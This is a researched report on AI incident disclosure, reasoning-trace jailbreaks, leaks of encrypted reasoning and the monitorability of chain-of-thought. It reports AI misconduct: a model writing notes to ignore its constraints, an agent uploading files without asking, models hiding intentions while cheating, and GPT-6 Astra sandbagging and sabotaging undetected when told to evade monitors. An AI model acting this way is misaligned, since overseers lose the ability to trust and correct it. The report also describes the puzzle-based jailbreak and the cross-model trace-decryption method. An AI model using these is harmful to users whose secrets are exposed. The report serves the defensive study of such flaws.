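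The drafters hope that the security industry's habit of sharing information about attackers between companies will make up for this. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but he was speaking of companies that had joined an alliance dedicated to sharing, and none of them had yet used SAFE to report on itself. Information about attackers is also less sensitive than a report in which the company's own agent is the attacker.

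#### Who has joined, and progress since August

Microsoft and Mistral belong to the alliance, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do not, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Three of these four non-members had just disclosed the incidents at Irregular. SAFE could still learn from the many companies that use the non-members' models, but those companies would not have seen what happened in the developers' own tests.

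Asked in October why OpenAI was absent, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said that several big companies had not signed up and that the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of applicants. He did not say that OpenAI was one of them. The alliance grew out of an open letter that called on the White House to support open-source AI. OpenAI and Google had signed that letter, so they weren't opposed to all of the alliance's aims. Developers that keep their main models closed may still hesitate to send their worst incidents to a body with that origin, though none has given this as a reason.

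Weatherford said Nvidia joined because it wanted to get ahead of the discussion in Washington about new laws. He also said some members would always ask whether sharing was best for their own company.

In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a proposal open for comment. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, joined the alliance in October, but its announcement, *Building AI security in the open* (2026), does not mention SAFE. There is no public sign that SAFE has received a report.

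### OpenAI's own disclosures

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced its own framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing what it calls misalignment. This includes cases where a model acts without authorisation, coordinates with other models or evades oversight. At the same time, OpenAI published six reports on behaviour it had found in training or testing over the previous months, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

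In one of the six cases, an unreleased research model wrote notes instructing itself to ignore its normal constraints. In another, an agent that needed a source to cite put files on the internet without asking the user. Neither caused a disaster, as far as the reports show, so they are the kind of event that Krell says companies never publish.

| | Forum agreement | SAFE, as drafted | OpenAI's framework |
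|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Six developers | Any member organisation | OpenAI |
| What they report | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and some near misses involving AI agents | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's models |
| Who learns of it | The other members | SAFE, affected organisations and often the public | The public |
| Who decides what qualifies | Each developer | Common rules | OpenAI |
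| Status | In use since 2025 | Proposal | Six reports published |

OpenAI's framework is practical because it already exists and any developer can read the results without joining anything. SpaceXAI and Mistral, for example, can check their own models for the same behaviour, which they cannot do through the Forum's private exchange.

The weakness of this process is that OpenAI chooses what to publish. Readers cannot tell whether the six reports cover nearly everything OpenAI found or only a small selection. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CBS News that the process was a step in the right direction but remained "internal and voluntary". OpenAI says that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that outsiders can examine. The evaluators it admitted in November could test that commitment by comparing its published reports with its internal records, if their terms give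 them access to those records.

A company that publishes its failures risks looking worse than competitors that don't. Common rules would reduce that risk, and the developers may be moving towards them. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with rivals on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body would be modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

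The brokers' organisation can fine and expel its members. If the AI companies gave their new body similar powers, it could require its members to report incidents, whereas the Forum can only invite reports. The new body would still depend on rules that the same companies had helped to write.

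## Two flaws in model reasoning and how they were disclosed

Reasoning traces can help investigators, as Opus 4.7's did after Irregular's tests, but reasoning also creates new kinds of flaw. Outside researchers published one in 2025 and another in 2026, and both affected several developers.

### What the label covers

The working label *reasoning-level flaw* covers two problems that need different fixes. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses a plain request for next week's discount code. A customer then puts the same request inside a long puzzle, and after working on it for several minutes, the assistant prints the code. In this case the reasoning itself is at fault, because the longer thinking weakened the refusal.

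Suppose the assistant refuses every time but writes the code in its hidden trace, and the service gives the customer an encrypted copy of that trace. If the customer finds a way to read the copy, the refusal has still worked as intended, and the fault lies in how the service stores and returns hidden reasoning.

Engineers can fix faulty handling of reasoning traces by changing how the service checks the encrypted copy, much as curl's team changed its code. A refusal that weakens during long reasoning comes from training, so a fix may miss variants of the attack, as with other jailbreaks.

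Other researchers use narrower terms. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cites a paper on "self-jailbreaking", in which a model uses its own reasoning to get around its safety training. Neither that term nor the names of particular attacks would cover an encrypted trace that leaks.

### Long reasoning that weakens refusals

Earlier research suggested that models refuse harmful requests more reliably when they reason for longer, and Timm and colleagues say the same of the models they tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception, an attack that combines a harmful request with a harmless puzzle that keeps the model reasoning, often for more than five minutes. ("Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace.) Zhao and colleagues published the study on 30 October 2025 and revised it on 11 November.

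#### Who took part

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credits the study to researchers at Oxford, Anthropic, Stanford and Martian, an AI company. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, calls it a joint study from Anthropic, Oxford and Stanford. Both descriptions leave out the first author, Jianli Zhao, whom the paper lists as independent and the core contributor.

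The other authors are Tingchen Fu of Oxford, Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, and Fazl Barez of Oxford and Martian. Barez is the contact for the paper, which does not list each author's contribution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Martian provided funding and credits for using models, so two developers supported a study that exposed flaws in their own models.

#### Which models were affected

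The researchers first tested s1-32B, an open model, on 100 harmful requests from a standard test set. The model complied with 27 of them when the researchers cut its reasoning short, 51 when it reasoned normally and 80 when they encouraged it to reason for longer. Nolan reports these percentages without saying that they come from a single open model.

The team then tried the full attack on four commercial models, using 100 requests from the same set. It also ran three older attacks designed for reasoning models.

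| Model | Developer | Success rate of the best older attack | Success rate of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | xAI | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22% | 94% |

A May 2026 version of the paper adds results for DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking, from four Chinese companies, and the attack succeeded every time on all four models. On GPT-5-mini, it succeeded on 68% to 76% of 50 requests, depending on the reasoning effort the researchers set. With so few requests, each figure could be off by about 12 percentage points, so the differences between settings may be due to chance.

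The rates call for some caution. A second model wrote the puzzles and revised them after seeing the target's responses, so the rates don't measure how often a single prompt works the first time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the grading, and the paper notes that automated graders can misjudge refusals.

One of the paper's examples of a successful attack on GPT-5 looks doubtful. The underlying request was for ways to stop a child labourer from talking to the police. In the printed answer, a supervisor limits what an apprentice may tell an inspector about trade secrets, with no mention of a child or the police. A stricter grader might have counted this as a failure. But the researchers graded the older attacks by the same standard, so lenient grading alone is unlikely to explain why success on Claude rose from 22% to 94%.

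#### Why it may work

Zhao and colleagues could not see inside the commercial models, so they looked for an explanation in Qwen3-14B, whose files anyone can download. As the model processes text, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers. The researchers subtracted the average list for harmless requests from the average list for harmful ones and called the result the *refusal direction*.

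Changing the model's state along this direction controlled whether the model refused. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it during harmless requests lowered compliance from 94% to 1%.

They could then measure how strongly the model was inclined to refuse at a given moment:

*R* = ⟨*h*, *v*⟩

Here *h* is the model's internal state at the end of the input and *v* is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. Both are lists of numbers, and the angle brackets mean multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A higher *R* means a stronger signal to refuse. The researchers varied the length of the puzzle reasoning from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. As the reasoning grew longer, *R* fell in the model's later layers for harmful requests but barely changed for harmless ones.

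Zhao and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text. The ratio of attention on the harmful request to attention on the puzzle fell from 0.190 to 0.158 as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Disabling the attention components that seemed most responsible weakened the refusal signal more than disabling randomly chosen ones. The researchers call the effect *refusal dilution*, in which the harmful request becomes a small part of what the model attends to and the refusal signal fades.

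The interventions are good evidence that this signal controls refusal in Qwen3-14B, but it is less certain that dilution explains the results for Gemini or Claude. The measured drop in attention is about 17%, which seems small beside success rates near 100%. Raising the reasoning effort setting also did not clearly make GPT-5-mini easier to jailbreak, although that setting may not directly control the trace's length.

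#### What the developers were told, and what happened next

Before publishing, the researchers gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI their logs, code and prompts, and offered to help. All four acknowledged the report, and the paper says several were evaluating ways to reduce the problem. An acknowledgement may not mean much, since xAI's reply to Barton-Cooper's jailbreak report that October was automated. The paper names none of the Chinese companies among the developers the researchers notified, though their models did no better.

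The paper reports no completed fix. Nolan describes a proposed defence that would monitor the refusal signal while the model reasons, and says it did well in early tests. The May 2026 version of the paper says only that effective defences may need a similar approach.

That version also includes no flagship model from 2026, so it can't show whether the attack still works on the leading systems. FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 don't settle this either, because they didn't measure this attack on its own. The four developers that received the prompts could rerun them on old and new models and publish both success rates. If the developers kept the prompts private, this would reveal nothing new to attackers.

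#### What the collaboration supplied

A developer can study its own model from the inside but has less reason to test seven competitors. This group tested models from eight developers and found the weakness in all of them, so one company's training is unlikely to be the cause. The mix of authors also makes the results harder to dismiss as a developer's attack on its rivals. One author worked at Anthropic, and the paper still reports a 94% success rate against Claude.

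Anthropic seems to have contributed expertise and credits rather than special access. The attack needed only the access a paying customer has, and the explanation came from work on open models. If Anthropic had let the researchers examine Claude's internal state, they could have checked whether refusal dilution occurs in Claude too.

### Hidden reasoning that other models could read

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning, partly so that competitors can't train on it. But a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation. Storing all of it would be expensive, and some customers don't want the company to keep their data. The companies' APIs therefore send an encrypted copy of the reasoning to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request. The customer can't read the copy, and the company can detect any changes to it.

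#### Green's report

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, found these encrypted copies while setting up a software agent and spent a weekend examining them. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, published on 29 May 2026, he showed that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a copy from one conversation in another, even under a different customer's account. He concluded that each company was probably protecting all its customers' reasoning with a single key.

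Green also found that the length of a model's reasoning could give away a secret the model had refused to reveal. A model may reason for longer about one possible value of the secret than about another, and an outsider can measure the difference.

Green's attempts to read the encrypted reasoning mostly failed. In one experiment, a social security number from one conversation appeared in another, but models generally continued to withhold information they had been told to keep secret. Green said he was not an expert in jailbreaks and hoped someone else would take the work further. Safeguards also led OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding assistants to refuse to help him look for confidential instructions, so he switched to a Chinese model, Kimi.

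Green reported both findings through the two companies' bug bounties:

- OpenAI said it could not reproduce them. Green sent his scripts, but by his account they arrived too late.
- Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications, though it might add a warning to its documentation for programmers.

He thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable and took the two replies as permission to publish. He still advised both companies to stop accepting encrypted reasoning outside the conversation or account it came from, though he couldn't say exactly what harm accepting it would do. He does not mention contacting Google.

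#### The August paper

A larger group found the harm that Green had been unable to demonstrate. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues tested the three companies' systems in early July and published their results in August as *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). The ELLIS Institute Tübingen led the project, whose eight authors also came from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the research programme MATS and two security companies, Snyk and AI Sequrity. They spent about $30,000 on access to the models.

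Researchers found that encrypted reasoning from a company's strongest models often worked in its cheaper ones, which had weaker safeguards. A cheaper model had to decrypt the reasoning to use it, and the researchers got it to write out the decrypted text, so they never had to break the stronger model's safeguards. Of the Claude models tested, only Fable 5 produced reasoning that no other model accepted, so Anthropic already had some way to limit which models could use another model's reasoning.

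To check how complete the recovered text was, Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 programming problems and compared the length of the text with the amount of reasoning the company had charged for. They report that the typical lengths matched for all three companies, and that 82% to 89% of traces were within 5% of the expected length. Matching lengths don't prove that every word is correct, and outsiders had no originals to compare the text with. But the recovered text also included real credentials that did not appear in the visible conversations, which would be hard to explain if the weaker model had made everything up.

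The flaw had four main consequences:

- Competitors could collect hidden reasoning to train their own models. The researchers estimate that decoding 10,000 traces would cost about $720.
- Outsiders could read private information in conversation logs that other people had published.
- Hidden reasoning could contain harmful details that a model had left out of its answer. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave carmakers harmless advice on preventing theft, while its trace listed weaknesses that thieves exploit.
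- An attacker could hide instructions in the encrypted part of a shared conversation. Someone who resumed that conversation would have no way of seeing them.

#### How much data was exposed

Programmers often publish logs of their work with AI agents so that others can reproduce it. Many don't realise that the logs contain encrypted reasoning. The researchers collected such logs from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the reasoning.

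| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Public sessions examined | 6,708 |
| Encrypted traces decoded | 315,320 |
| Traces with at least one private item | 1,028 (0.3%) |
| Sessions with at least one real sensitive item | 328 (4.9%) |
| Private items from real users' sessions | 704 |
| Private items from real users' sessions that were missing from the visible conversation | 64 |

The paper's headline figures are 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. Some came from standard tests in which researchers gave the agent an invented person's details, so the totals overstate the harm to real people. Real users' sessions contained 126 credentials: 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. An API key lets a program use a service in the account holder's name, so a thief could run up bills or access the owner's data.

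Of the 704 items from real users, 640 also appeared in the readable part of the log, so their owners had already exposed them regardless of this flaw. The other 64 are more worrying, because the people who published those logs could not have found them by checking the text. Some may have tried to protect themselves by asking an agent to remove secrets from a project, but the model sometimes responds to such requests by listing the secrets in its hidden reasoning to keep track of what to delete.

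The sample is weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere, because people choose which logs to publish. The researchers expect private logs to contain more sensitive information, but an attacker would first have to obtain those logs.

#### Private notice and repairs

Before publication, the group gave full technical details to the affected model providers, Hugging Face, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The researchers contacted each company themselves, so this was multi-party disclosure without a separate coordinator. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and by August the attacks no longer worked.

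According to Panfilov and colleagues, the providers largely solved the problem by tightening their checks on encrypted reasoning, for example by tying each trace to the conversation and model that produced it. Green had recommended something very similar in May. If OpenAI and Anthropic had followed his advice then, the August attack would probably have failed against them. Unlike the August group, however, Green could not show them passwords, only that their systems accepted the copied reasoning.

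The August paper describes the companies' earlier response more harshly than Green did. It says the providers had acknowledged no security implications. That matches what Anthropic told Green, but OpenAI had told him it could not reproduce his results. Researchers need to answer the first response with evidence of harm and the second with better instructions for reproducing the flaw.

The repairs did not stop every leak. In August, Xint, a company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities, discovered that OpenAI's hidden reasoning could still leak through a feature that condenses long conversations into encrypted summaries. OpenAI fixed this on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. The magazine also reports that OpenAI had recently stopped an attempt by others to extract its models' hidden reasoning,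 so interest in such attacks extends beyond researchers.

No fix can make the traces completely secret while models continue to use them. A model must be able to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it, and someone may find a way to make the model repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise users never to treat encrypted reasoning as a safe place for confidential information.

The fixes also stopped safety researchers from comparing real traces with the summaries that companies provide, which they had briefly been able to do. In one maths problem, the official summary showed Opus 4.8 working towards a solution, but the decoded trace gave the correct answer before any of the work. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that companies consider leaving the reasoning of older models unencrypted, so that more people can check it. Developers have a reason to refuse, since competitors could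 use the traces to copy their models.

#### Logs that were already public

Anyone who decoded a published log before the API repairs may still have its contents, and a stolen credential works until its owner replaces it. Deleting the log now would not remove copies that other people have already made. A future flaw could also make old encrypted traces readable again if the company still accepts the key that protects them.

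Panfilov and colleagues advise people to treat any secret that an agent handled in a shared log as exposed. Raymond (2026), in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, likewise tells programmers to check their old logs and change credentials where necessary. Panfilov and colleagues also recommend removing the encrypted reasoning from future logs altogether, because users can't search it for secrets.

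The group worked with the platforms that hosted the data and deleted the recovered secrets as soon as it had classified and counted them. This limited the risk of another leak but made it harder to warn owners individually. The published accounts do not include the number of owners who received a warning or changed their credentials.

#### What each party supplied

Green brought independence and knowledge of cryptography. He noticed a weakness that the companies had either missed or accepted, but he lacked the skill with jailbreaks to show why it mattered. The August group had that skill, and the money and people to test three companies' systems and hundreds of thousands of traces. It compared the three systems and found that they shared a risky design, which no company would have learned by examining only its own.

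Only the companies could make the repairs, because they held the keys and ran the servers. After Green's report, OpenAI and Anthropic could each have tested their own cheaper models without outside help. Google may not have had that chance. Its system had the same weakness, and all three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but there is no public account of OpenAI or Anthropic passing Green's warning on to Google.

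## Whether reasoning-level flaws need joint work

OpenAI and Anthropic could each have acted on Green's warning without the other's help. Some researchers nevertheless treat flaws in model reasoning as a problem that no single organisation can handle. Their case rests on four premises, and different people hold different ones:

- *Developers share these flaws because they train models in similar ways.* Bieringer and colleagues write that known weaknesses in AI generally don't depend on the model. The long puzzles that jailbroke models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic fit that description.
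- *A developer can't simply patch them.* Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks whether companies that answer harmful prompts with new safeguards are prepared to govern the underlying capability, which in this case is long reasoning.
- *Nobody has all the evidence.* Outsiders can't see hidden reasoning, and each developer sees only its own. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore calls on developers to give third parties access to reasoning traces.
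- *Some remedies work only if competitors adopt them too.* The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes this claim about readable reasoning in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that every task needs several organisations. Organisations could look for flaws together, repair them together or agree on common rules, and a reason for doing one of these may not apply to the others.

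### Shared causes

If similar training produces similar flaws, reasoning models from different developers should fail in the same ways. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one in each of three model families, using 35 attacks in seven categories. Overall, attacks succeeded slightly less often on the reasoning models (42.5%) than on the non-reasoning ones (45.5%), but there were large differences between attacks and between families.

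| Attack | DeepSeek, without → with reasoning | Qwen, without → with reasoning | Llama, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (software that writes and refines jailbreaks) | 3.7% → 81.5% | 40.7% → 81.5% | 48.1% → 25.9% |
| Malicious text added to the end of a request | 0% → 47.4% | 0% → 42.3% | 23.1% → 0% |
| Requests for malware | 89.5% → 64.2% | 88.6% → 61.7% | 75.1% → 70.6% |

DeepSeek's and Qwen's reasoning models were far more vulnerable to the first two attacks than their non-reasoning counterparts, as the premise predicts. In the Llama family, the reasoning model was the less vulnerable one. Krishna and colleagues suspect that this model, which Nvidia built, had some defence that the others lacked, but they don't identify it.

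The TAP rates are all multiples of 1/27, so each is probably based on only 27 answers. A rise from one success to 22 is still too large to be chance. A bigger problem is that the paired models differ in more than reasoning. Nvidia's model is smaller than the Meta Llama model it was compared with, and Qwen's non-reasoning model specialises in programming.

FAR.AI's tests found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for one developer's model and none for another's. An attack that works on one reasoning model is therefore a good reason to test the others, but it doesn't show that they are all affected. Similar training may give models the same weakness, but each developer's safeguards determine whether an attacker can use it.

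The leak of encrypted reasoning had a different shared cause. Three companies had chosen similar ways to send the reasoning to customers, and each could change its system without retraining a model.

### What one developer can repair

Google said its AI bounty excludes jailbreaks because they need long-term, cross-disciplinary work. The statement also covered planted instructions and what SecurityWeek calls alignment issues, so it wasn't specifically about reasoning. Cross-disciplinary work needn't involve other companies, since Google employs security engineers, machine-learning researchers and policy staff. The statement supports the view that repairs are slow, but offers little evidence about whether rivals have to make them together.

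After the first year of its AI bounties, Google said it would offer grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks. It wanted to learn how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates, work that comes before repairing them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that fixes need long-term effort, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two sides may have different fixes in mind. Suppose a developer trains a filter on five examples of a harmful request inside a long puzzle. The filter may learn to recognise other puzzles but miss the same request inside a long accounting exercise. A filter that checks the model's answers should do better, since dangerous instructions look much the same whatever came before them. Neither filter stops long reasoning from weakening the model's refusals, which takes longer to fix.

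OpenAI's recent models show how much a company can change jailbreak resistance by itself. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on 3 September, OpenAI reports that new training techniques made Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long tasks. Two months later, the system card (safety report) for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, described a decline in jailbreak resistance that led OpenAI to adjust which high-risk requests the model refuses, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but neither change depended on anything its competitors did.

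Competitors can still help each other make such repairs faster. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to exchange jailbreak data and defences routinely, much as makers of self-driving cars share crash data. If five examples are enough to block a class of attacks, a developer benefits greatly from receiving those five before an attacker finds them, because it can then train its own filter.

### Evidence that nobody holds in full

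Developers could let outsiders compare their models' reasoning without publishing any traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for this: how natural the language of the traces is, how faithfully the traces reflect the model's reasoning, how well a monitor detects problems, and how much reading the traces helps the monitor. An audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published some of this information, but none published all of it.

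A recent AISI test shows why a summary from the developer may not be enough. AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules of a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of these cases when it was given only GPT-6 Astra's actions, and 51% when it was also given the complete reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) notes that OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the reasoning. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for actions that looked suspicious on their own.

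AISI warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. It could have checked for this by giving the full traces to another company's model, but OpenAI had asked it to temporarily process them only with OpenAI's models. AISI said that this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Exame doesn't give the reason for the request, though OpenAI hides its models' reasoning partly to keep competitors from training on it.

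Embedded evaluators can overcome some of this secrecy. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's work at OpenAI includes assessing whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. That arrangement covers only OpenAI, but METR has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could compare their reasoning traces if both companies allowed it.

### Readable reasoning as a common norm

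In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper on the safety value of readable reasoning traces. They wrote as individuals, but their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and AISI. They recommend using automated monitors to read a model's trace and flag any intention to misbehave, which models have sometimes stated openly in phrases like "Let's sabotage". *Monitorability* is how well a monitor or a person can detect such misbehaviour.

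The paper explains why a trace can reveal so much. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a design that processes each piece of text through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves from lower layers to higher ones, and can return to the lower layers only if the model writes something and then reads it. A long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, therefore has to pass through the written trace. Models learn language from human writing, so people can normally understand the trace.

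On easier tasks a model may write down its reasoning only out of habit, and it could stop. Even on hard tasks, the trace may contain the harmless part of the reasoning while the rest stays inside the model. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as an extra layer of protection, and warn that several developments could weaken it:

- *More training on results alone.* If a model earns rewards only for correct answers, nothing keeps its reasoning in plain English.
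- *Training the trace directly.* A developer may reward traces for being short or looking harmless. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that too much pressure of this kind taught models to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat on tasks.
- *Training the answer to look good.* The same parts of a model usually produce both the trace and the answer, so this training can change the trace too.
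- *New designs.* A model that can do more reasoning internally has less need to write it down.

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version. But they don't propose a ban, and they accept that a small loss of monitorability may be worthwhile if it makes a model much better behaved. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) later recommended similar industry norms, under which developers would publish such tests and, all else equal, avoid training traces to "look nice".

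#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning trace and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. In the system card, OpenAI called the overall change in monitorability a "substantial decrease", The Stack reported.

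OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and thought the risk might largely concern tasks that need little reasoning. In its simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That result is less reassuring if the flagging system relied on reasoning traces, because Astra reveals less in them.

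Astra's design attracted most of the criticism. It uses *recurrent depth*, which runs information through some of the model's layers more than once before the model writes the next piece of text. This lets the model do more processing between written words. A model with 100 layers that runs them all twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. The article also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a written reasoning trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 succeeded 20% of the time, for example, Astra would succeed about 68% of the time.

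Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique. He said the longest path of calculation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to design.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), which OpenAI published in November, partly supports him. The researchers measured how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control what a trace contains. Some design changes improved reasoning without a trace, but so did better prediction of ordinary text, the basic aim of a model's early training. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the use of text written by other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers acknowledge that both measures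 are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, but they conclude that more capable models will probably be harder to monitor.

This supports the premise of shared causes more strongly than the jailbreak tests do. A developer can reject recurrent depth, but it can hardly stop trying to predict text better. The trend continued with OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests, though monitors with access to both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

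#### Why one company's choice affects its rivals

OpenAI's choice can make readable reasoning a commercial disadvantage, although it does not make Claude's reasoning any less readable. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors adopting its technique and taking it further.

IAPS calls the cost of keeping reasoning readable the *monitorability tax*. Suppose this tax is *t* for one developer. Readable reasoning is worth *b* to the developer, because it helps catch its own misbehaving agents, and *B* to society as a whole, including the developer. There are then three possibilities:

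- If *b* is greater than *t*, the developer will keep its model's reasoning readable without an agreement.
- If *t* is greater than *B*, readable reasoning costs more than it is worth.
- If *t* lies between *b* and *B*, society gains from readable reasoning, but a developer that pays for it alone loses out to competitors.

Only the last case requires common rules, so the need for them depends largely on the size of the tax. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped designs like Astra's can match ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power. An ordinary model would then need two to ten times as much, which few companies would accept unless their competitors did too. Kahn gives no figure for Astra, which only partly uses the technique. The tax can also arise without a new design. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a small model that reasons for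 longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power.

The tax would be lower if developers could restore readability after the rest of the training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its answer. The measure is *mutual information*:

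*I*(trace; answer) = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer | trace)

*H*(answer) is the uncertainty about the answer before reading the trace, and *H*(answer | trace) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the shop's assistant gives away the discount code half the time. The mutual information is one bit, the amount in a coin toss, if the trace always shows whether the assistant will give away the code, and zero if the trace looks the same either way.

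The researchers tested this method on three models whose traces had become less useful to monitors, for instance because training had compressed the traces or taught the models to hide things. Monitorability improved in all three. A developer could use the method without anyone else's agreement. However, it may not help with a model like Astra, because none of the three kinds of damage came from recurrent depth.

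#### What a common rule could require

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another co-author of the position paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. He said political will would not be enough without "thoughtful technical specifications".

A rule could limit a model's design, for example by capping how many layers it may use between pieces of written text. An inspector with access to the model could check this fairly easily. But based on OpenAI's evidence, monitorability would keep falling as models became better at predicting text, even if every company obeyed the rule.

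The alternative is to set a minimum score on a monitoring test. This would cover every cause of decline, but companies would dispute the test. A contributor to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" means internal reasoning that people can't read) predicts repeated disputes over whether testers tried hard enough to make a model misbehave. Each dispute would come after the company had built the model and had strong reasons to release it. AISI's results illustrate the difficulty of agreeing on a test, since the same monitor missed 19% or 51% of violations depending on what it was allowed to read.

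IAPS considers preserving monitoring through voluntary agreements, national policy and international agreements, and outlines how to verify compliance with each. Current norms are only recommendations. OpenAI followed the advice to publish its results, but neither the position paper nor the Forum's brief could prevent the decline OpenAI reported.

### Finding, repairing and making rules

The four premises have different consequences for three of the problems discussed so far.

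| | Puzzles that weaken refusals | Leaking encrypted reasoning | Less readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | One group of outside and company researchers | Outside researchers | OpenAI, in its own tests, and outsiders |
| Who can repair it | Each developer, though nobody has reported a complete fix | Each developer | Possibly each developer, through extra training |
| Whether it needs a common rule | No clear need | No clear need | Yes, if readable reasoning is expensive enough |

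For finding flaws, an independent group matters more than an alliance of developers. Small teams with ordinary access found both the puzzle attack and the encryption flaw. The case for joint work is weakest for repairs, because each developer must change its own model or servers, although examples from competitors can save time. It is strongest for common rules, but only those on readable reasoning, where a company that acts alone may lose business.

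### The costs of joint work

Involving more participants increases the risk of a leak, and reasoning traces are unusually sensitive because they can contain users' passwords and competitors can train on them. Staff who work with outsiders may also come under suspicion. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, the position paper's lead authors, later joined OpenAI and were two of the three employees it dismissed while it was negotiating with outside evaluators. Balesni said the three had been pushing for industry-wide commitments on monitoring, which required them to talk to third parties every day. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

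Joint rules also take time. On 6 September 2026, Pachocki called for international coordination in his essay *An Alien Mind*, and by November OpenAI had a new model that was harder to monitor in some tests. A developer can publish its results or go back to an earlier version of a model without waiting for its competitors. If it waits for an agreement first, models' reasoning may have become harder to read by the time the companies reach one.

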